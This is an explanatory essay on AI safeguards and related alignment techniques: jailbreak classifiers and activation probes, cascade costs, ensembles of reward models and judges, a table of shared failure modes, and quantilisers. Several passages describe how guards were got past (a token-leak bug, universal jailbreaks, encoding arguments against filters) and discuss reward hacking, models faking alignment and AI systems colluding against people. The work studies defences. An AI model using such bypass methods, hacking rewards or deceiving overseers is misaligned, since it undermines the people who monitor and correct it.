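The early evidence came from image classifiers. Most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect the altered images and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten of these detectors, all published within about a year. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also beat the detectors without access to their internals, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a chatbot.

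Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of altered images when the attacker ignored them. When the attacker took them into account, the attack worked every time and altered the images only about 10% more. On CIFAR-10's colour pictures, for which the designers had made no claims, catching 70% of altered images meant wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary ones. Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger tests in which most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed.

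Filters also block harmless requests, which is hard to avoid for some subjects because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a flaw in a program. Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). And the model behind the filter remains as dangerous as before, so anyone who gets around the filter, or obtains the model without it, can use all of the model's dangerous capabilities.

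### Can an output filter be complete?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that a perfect filter is impossible even in principle. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that no algorithm can tell from the text of every possible program whether the program will behave in some forbidden way, so no filter can recognise all malicious software. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but note that detecting viruses is very hard on real computers too.

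Their second argument applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that a filter that blocks a text must also block every coded version the user can decode. Suppose there are only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. A user whose code swaps A and D can receive A and decode it to get D. The filter has no information about which code the user has, so it must block A as well. It must block B and C for the same reason. A consistent filter therefore blocks either everything or nothing. The general proof pairs forbidden outputs with permitted ones in the same way.

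The proof is valid, but it relies on two strong assumptions, that the model applies the code without mistakes and that the filter judges the output without knowing what the user asked for. It also shows only that a filter can't be right every time. A filter could still stop most attempts and make the rest slow and unreliable. Glukhov and colleagues wanted developers to treat filtering as a computer security problem, because security engineers handle unsolvable problems by combining imperfect measures such as restricting access and monitoring users.

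### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than catch every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some field, such as chemical or biological weapons. A novice who wants to make a weapon has to get many steps right and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a good answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of ten good answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry and look things up elsewhere, so this calculation exaggerates the benefit of a guard, but it explains why an imperfect one might still be worth having.

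Constitutional classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that specifies what to allow and what to block. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The developer then translates and paraphrases these examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results together with a stock of harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without retraining the main model.

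One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the output as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can still read an answer as it appears, which they couldn't do if the guard had to wait for the complete answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitting 113 reports. None of them got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The closest attempt relied on a bug that let people read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which showed that the model behind a guard keeps producing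 the harmful text.

On a sample of prompts from this test, refusal training alone let 14% of attacks through. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable as a product.

The best-known figures come from a later system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. However, people had spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier version, which used too much compute and refused too many requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation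 Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation. Sharma and colleagues report none, so this probably refers to a later round of testing.

### Checking the whole exchange

Further testing showed that separate input and output classifiers missed some attacks because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a replacement built in three steps, beginning with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request that led to it.

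This also weakens the argument of Glukhov and colleagues, which depends on judging the output alone. The attacks made the model much less capable, too. When Anthropic tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. But the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

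Attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the older pair of classifiers. But the exchange classifier is a fairly large model that processes every answer as well as every request, so it needed 50% more computation.

### What a cascade costs

The second step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The first stage can afford many false positives, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. The average cost per exchange is

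cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of traffic passed on. In Anthropic's system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, the total is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. Newer models and more efficient software brought further savings, and the whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier.

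The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so passing on less traffic would save little. Even if the first stage passed on nothing, the total would still be 0.33. To make the guard use much less compute, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost none.

Cascades also have a security problem. If an attacker can make the weak first stage give a low score, the strong second stage never checks the exchange. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and it is hard to know how low without letting people attack the cascade.

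### How linear probes became safeguards

The first stage, which added almost no computation, was a linear probe, a tool researchers had originally developed to study how networks work. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations in an image network to predict what was in the picture, so they could see what each layer contributed. In one well-known network, the error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the end, improving at almost every layer. They compared probes to thermometers and stressed that measuring must not affect the network.

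A probe used as a guard still doesn't change the network's weights, but its output now determines whether the user gets an answer. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

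In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with biological weapons. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier. One that kept a running average of its score and used the highest value did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The attacks in this test were aimed at other systems, so the team warned that probes might do worse against people trying to beat them.

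The January 2026 system needed a probe that could stop an answer partway through, but the training labels applied to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that shared opening as "50% harmful". Anthropic therefore gave the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight in the loss. A token with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0, since e³ ≈ 20. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the loss.

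Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag. If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −1 each, the average is (8 − 15)/16, or about −0.4. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the finished probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

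### How the combined system performed

The final version runs the probe on everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the system needs about 5.5% of the compute required to run the second stage on everything, compared with 43% before. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as Anthropic measured.

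The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
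| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and plausible. Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction compared with the older pair is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

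Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate at 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the version of the older pair in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from changes unrelated to exchange classifiers or probes. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

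The security figures are more precise than the evidence supports. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, comprising 198,000 attempts, produced one serious weakness. At the older pair's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system is probably at least as secure as the older pair and needs far less compute, but counts of one, two and five weaknesses are too small to rank the last three systems. Changes to the bounty rules, the questions and the guarded model also make the systems harder to compare.

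Bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers. In the bounty for the two-stage cascade, no single attack got fully detailed answers to all the questions. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Guards at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses probes in the publicly available versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was the length of the prompts, which can reach a million tokens. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1, the average score is still almost exactly −1. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

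Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a million-token prompt has a million chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. It was trained only on shorter prompts, and training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

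The team also built a cascade that allows prompts with a low probe score, blocks those with a high score, and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the difference is within the margin of uncertainty, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. The probe was much weaker against attacks that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection, missing 42% of them while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

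The dense linear probe, which had beaten sparse autoencoder features in Google DeepMind's 2025 experiment, needed considerable redesign before it worked on real traffic. The results also show why a test on short, familiar prompts is a poor measure of how well a guard works in use.

OpenAI added guards of this type in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers that read the activations of the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations for suspicious patterns that span several of them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

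Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the extra blocks fall on harmless users, so the increase doesn't mean that the safeguards stop ten times as many criminals. The company lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### One model, with and without its guard

Anthropic went further in June 2026 by selling the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shared model as unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has the full set of guards and is open to the public. Mythos 5 has some of them removed and is available only to approved organisations, such as those that defend critical software. Filters had once been criticised for leaving the underlying model unchanged, but this allowed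 Anthropic to give trusted users the model's full abilities without training a second one.

When the guard flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, still far above January's 0.05% refusal rate, even allowing for the many requests a session can contain. The new guard covers most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and Anthropic deliberately set it to block many requests that are probably harmless. January's low refusal rate therefore depended on guarding a narrow subject, and a more worried developer can choose to block more.

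Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. This policy and the restricted access to Mythos 5 are close to what Glukhov and colleagues had recommended. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's guard and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and the guard blocks such requests, which are probably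 harmless, only as a precaution.

That seems a fair defence of the guard, but the episode also shows how much a company depends on a guard when that guard is the main difference between a public model and a restricted one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

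## When does combining flawed methods help?

Adversarial training and classifier guards both returned as parts of larger systems, on the theory that imperfect safeguards can be strong when combined. That theory comes from ensembling, itself a revived technique. An ensemble may average its members' outputs, take a vote, or raise an alarm if any member does. The idea goes back at least to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and the votes are independent, the majority gets more reliable as the group grows. A majority of three such voters, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time. But AI models and safeguards are seldom independent, so the benefit of combining them depends mostly on how many mistakes they share.

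### The variance of an average

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, such as how harmful a request is. Each model's error averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size). Any two models' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The variance of the sum of the n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the formula. Adding models shrinks only the second term.

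With five models and ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.8σ² + 0.2σ²/5 = 0.84σ². With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.1σ² + 0.9σ²/5 = 0.28σ². Five models that make much the same mistakes therefore remove only 16% of the variance, and any number of such models would remove less than 20%. In general, n correlated models reduce the variance as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models at ρ = 0.8 and about 3.6 at ρ = 0.1.

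A weak method can be worth reviving if its failures are independent of the existing safeguard's. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of attacks. One possible addition misses only 5%, but the existing safeguard misses all of those too, so the pair misses 5%. Another misses 30%, but independently of the existing safeguard, so the pair misses 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The second method is the better addition, even though it misses six times as many attacks on its own.

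### Searching for the shared mistake

The formula describes average performance on a fixed set of inputs. An attacker looks for inputs on which every safeguard fails, and the average correlation is weak evidence about whether any exist.

Imagine four equally common kinds of attack, A, B, C and D, and two systems of three detectors, where each detector misses two kinds. In the first system, the detectors miss A and B, A and C, and A and D. In the second, they miss B and C, B and D, and C and D. In both systems, each detector misses half of all attacks and any two detectors both miss a quarter, so the correlation between any two is zero, just as it would be if they were independent. But an attacker who discovers A can beat the first system every time, while no attack gets past all three detectors in the second.

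*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all members of a group fail together. Chen also tested 67 language models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small count, the exact rate is uncertain.

Searching also magnifies small errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several AI judges. If the judges' average error has variance v and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

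√(2v × ln K)

leaving aside any constant bias. With σ = 1, the weakly correlated judges above have v = 0.28, and the limit for 1,000 answers is about 1.97. The strongly correlated judges, with v = 0.84, have the same limit for only ten answers. Diversity helps, but a longer search can use up the benefit.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't reliably warn of the problem either. If every judge gives 8 to an answer worth 5, the scores look the same as those for an answer worth 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions, so developers need an outside check on quality, such as running a program to see whether it works.

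### Joining weak defences

In 2016, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, a method that trains several neural networks from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Ensembles looked promising for safety because a system could hand over to a person when its networks disagreed. However, an attacker can look for inputs on which the networks all give the same wrong answer.

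*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against altered images, assuming the attacker knew how each one worked. One defence compared a classifier's answers on the original picture, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. It was at best slightly stronger than reducing the colours alone. Another combined a general classifier with specialists in commonly confused classes. Fooling all of them on handwritten digits took changes 81% larger than fooling a single classifier, but the changes were still small and the attack worked on every image.

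The third defence combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker who targeted all three together could still beat them. On small colour pictures, the average change needed to do this was 0.18, up from 0.11 with no detector, but still too small to see. The detectors shared many weaknesses, but not all. Images built to fool either of the two neural network detectors also fooled the third, a statistical test on the classifier's activations, more than 90% of the time, while images built to fool the statistical test fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

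*ATHENA* (2020) was more hopeful. It trained each classifier on a differently transformed version of the images, and argued that two or three transformations are too few to resist every attack but that a large, varied collection can resist the attacks that those miss. More members can help if they fail differently, but numbers alone are not enough. The specialist ensemble that He and colleagues defeated already had 21 members for the ten digits.

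### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembling regained attention as a defence against reward hacking. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. This can happen without an attacker, because the training itself searches for answers that score higher than they should.

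Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement

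Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If all five models score another answer at 2.5, it gets 2.5 under every rule. The mean therefore ranks the first answer higher, while both cautious rules rank the second higher.

A much larger "gold" reward model labelled the training data in place of people, and in some runs the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no reward hacking, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small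 KL penalty for straying from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

These results look excellent, but all five ensemble members started from the same pretrained model (one already trained on a large body of text), and the human preferences were simulated. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results for reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that shared pretraining was the reason.

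In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that suspicion, using real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in the later training. All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on answers chosen to score highly on one of them, especially if their pretraining differed.

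On a summarisation task, the team used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of many summaries. A still larger model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when the team used a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Gleave and Irving's explanation was therefore at least partly right, and varying the pretraining helped repair the technique.

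Combining reward models in an ensemble did not eliminate reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. The members of the ensemble all rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in its training data, but that far from this data its members can all be confidently wrong in the same direction. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards these unfamiliar kinds of answers.

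### Averaging the weights instead

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much memory and computation to score an answer as one model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. If three models have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the same weight, the merged model uses 0.4. Developers still have to train all the models, but afterwards they only run the merged one.

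Averaging the weights of separately trained networks would normally produce a useless model, because the networks can organise the same calculation in different ways. It works when they start from the same pretrained model and their weights don't move too far apart. Ramé and colleagues merged reward models that differed in the order of their training data, their training settings and the checkpoint from an earlier stage of training at which they started. In a summarisation experiment, a language model trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a stand-in for human preferences. Merging also reduced the influence of incorrect labels, because different runs memorise them in different ways and averaging preserves what the runs have in common.

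Combined models can share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. Weight averaging requires shared pretraining, so it is a less computationally intensive replacement for the weaker kind of ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another merged reward model, describes ensembles that save computation in similar ways, by sharing one network with several small output layers or by adding a small set of trainable weights for each member. These designs are practical, but the more the members share, the less reason there is to expect their errors to differ.

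### Panels of AI judges in 2026

Several tests in 2026 found that using models from different companies adds less diversity than would be expected from the number of models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the 71.8% of the best single judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and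 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli's comparison somewhat understates the value of panels. People disagreed about many of these questions, so some answers counted as shared errors may have been reasonable readings. Developers also may not know in advance which judge will be best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel still did better, on average, than a judge picked at random. But even with access to the right answers, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges.

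*SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In samples of 100 pairs of answers, wrongly counting every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

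Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer about 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge, and they overrated the chosen answer less. None of the other rules for combining scores, including the cautious ones that had worked so well for Coste and colleagues, clearly picked better answers than the plain mean. But the answers came from a very small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

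A panel can be useful even if it provides only as much information as two or three independent judges. Its members can also be different kinds of model. Anthropic's guard, for example, improved from pairing a probe with a classifier.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Defence in depth applies the logic of ensembles to whole safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, examines whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. It starts with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

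Even a small correlation between techniques' failures can make them much more likely to all fail at once. Suppose ten techniques all fail under one condition that occurs 1% of the time, and their other failures are independent. If each technique fails 10% of the time overall, the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. Yet all ten fail together about 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

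Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by reasoning through seven techniques. Three of them train a model on feedback, either from people, from an AI system, or from a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). The fourth is debate. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.

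For each technique, they judged whether seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
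- **Spillover:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Checking:** judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
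|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
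| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. On this analysis, combining these three techniques therefore adds little protection, although they are affordable and fit easily into current training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost too much for companies racing each other. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to develop them. Among the cheaper options, they favour combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one vulnerability, dangerous generalisation.

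They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that duplicates existing protection, and that some methods are worth keeping in reserve in case conditions change and the current ones stop working. Both are good reasons not to discard a method just because it loses to the baseline.

### Judgement in place of measurement

The table can help identify possible shared failures, but it doesn't show how likely they are. A "yes" may stand for a 1% or a 90% risk. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column may also fail in different cases. For example, a deceptive model might fool human raters without hiding the signs of deception in its activations.

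Dung and Mai deliberately chose columns for general conditions that might affect many techniques, and left out weaknesses specific to one. That makes sense for finding common failures, but it makes the techniques look more alike than a complete list would. The table could also understate their similarity, because a condition that nobody has thought of could defeat two techniques that have no listed condition in common.

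Some entries are debatable even on the paper's own reasoning. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also describe high capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. Debate's "no" for deception relies on proofs that honest strategies can succeed, which don't guarantee that training will find them. If that entry became a "yes", debate and representation engineering would share two weaknesses, and the case for combining them would be much weaker. Dung and Mai do describe their analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

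Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring and other safeguards that work around a model instead of changing its training, so their results have little bearing on the combination companies now rely on most, a safety-trained model with classifier guards. Developers can measure how much the failures of these layers overlap. They can attack each layer separately, check how often the same attacks beat the others, and then attack the whole system at once, much as He and colleagues did with image detectors. Nobody can yet run that test on the deceptions of a future system more capable than its supervisors, so judgements like Dung and Mai's are the best guide available for those failures.

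## Do dropped techniques usually come back?

Adversarial training, sparsity penalties, debate, classifier guards and ensembling all came back after losing favour. They are poor evidence of how often dropped techniques return, because they were chosen for having been revived. A fairer sample would consist of techniques chosen for some other reason, ideally because someone thought they had no future.

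In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant asked which ideas the field had more or less abandoned, and suggested six:

- **Impact measures**, which penalise side effects
- **Quantilisers**, which pick one of the better actions at random instead of the best one
- **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL)**, in which an AI system doesn't know what a person wants and has to learn it while helping them
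- **Market making**, in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction
- **Microscope AI**, which means studying a trained model to learn what it knows, without letting it act
- **STEM AI**, which means training a model only on science and engineering, so that it learns little about people

Participants disputed much of the list in their replies. One thought market making was no more abandoned than debate, since all such schemes are hard to get working. Another expected companies to turn to microscope AI as soon as a training run looked truly dangerous. A third agreed that researchers had largely abandoned CIRL, but still considered it basically the right idea.

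The most instructive reply was the checkable claim that quantilisers had returned by accident, as the KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

### What a quantiliser guarantees

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers because a system that maximises a goal may find extreme ways to achieve it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

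A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. Actions in that 1% become 100 times as likely as before and the rest become impossible, so for any action

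probability under the quantiliser ≤ base probability / q

If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous, the quantiliser's chance is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the goal mistakenly ranks the disaster first, and nobody has to know in advance what the disaster would be.

The bound is much less comforting if people do the disastrous thing one time in a thousand, because the quantiliser could then do it one time in ten. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the factors multiply. A quantiliser that chooses each of three steps separately can make a particular three-step plan up to a million (100³) times as likely.

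*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, though the aim was to move forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games, and quantilisers did better. Compared with a system that just imitated human players, a quantiliser did clearly better in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also proved that the guarantee is useful only if the reward never underrates an action by more than some fixed amount.

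A reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Running one is easier, because a developer can generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability rises at most 100-fold, the same bound as for q = 0.01. The drawback is that the developer has to generate 100 answers every time.

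### Is the KL penalty a quantiliser?

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, derives the best possible result:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

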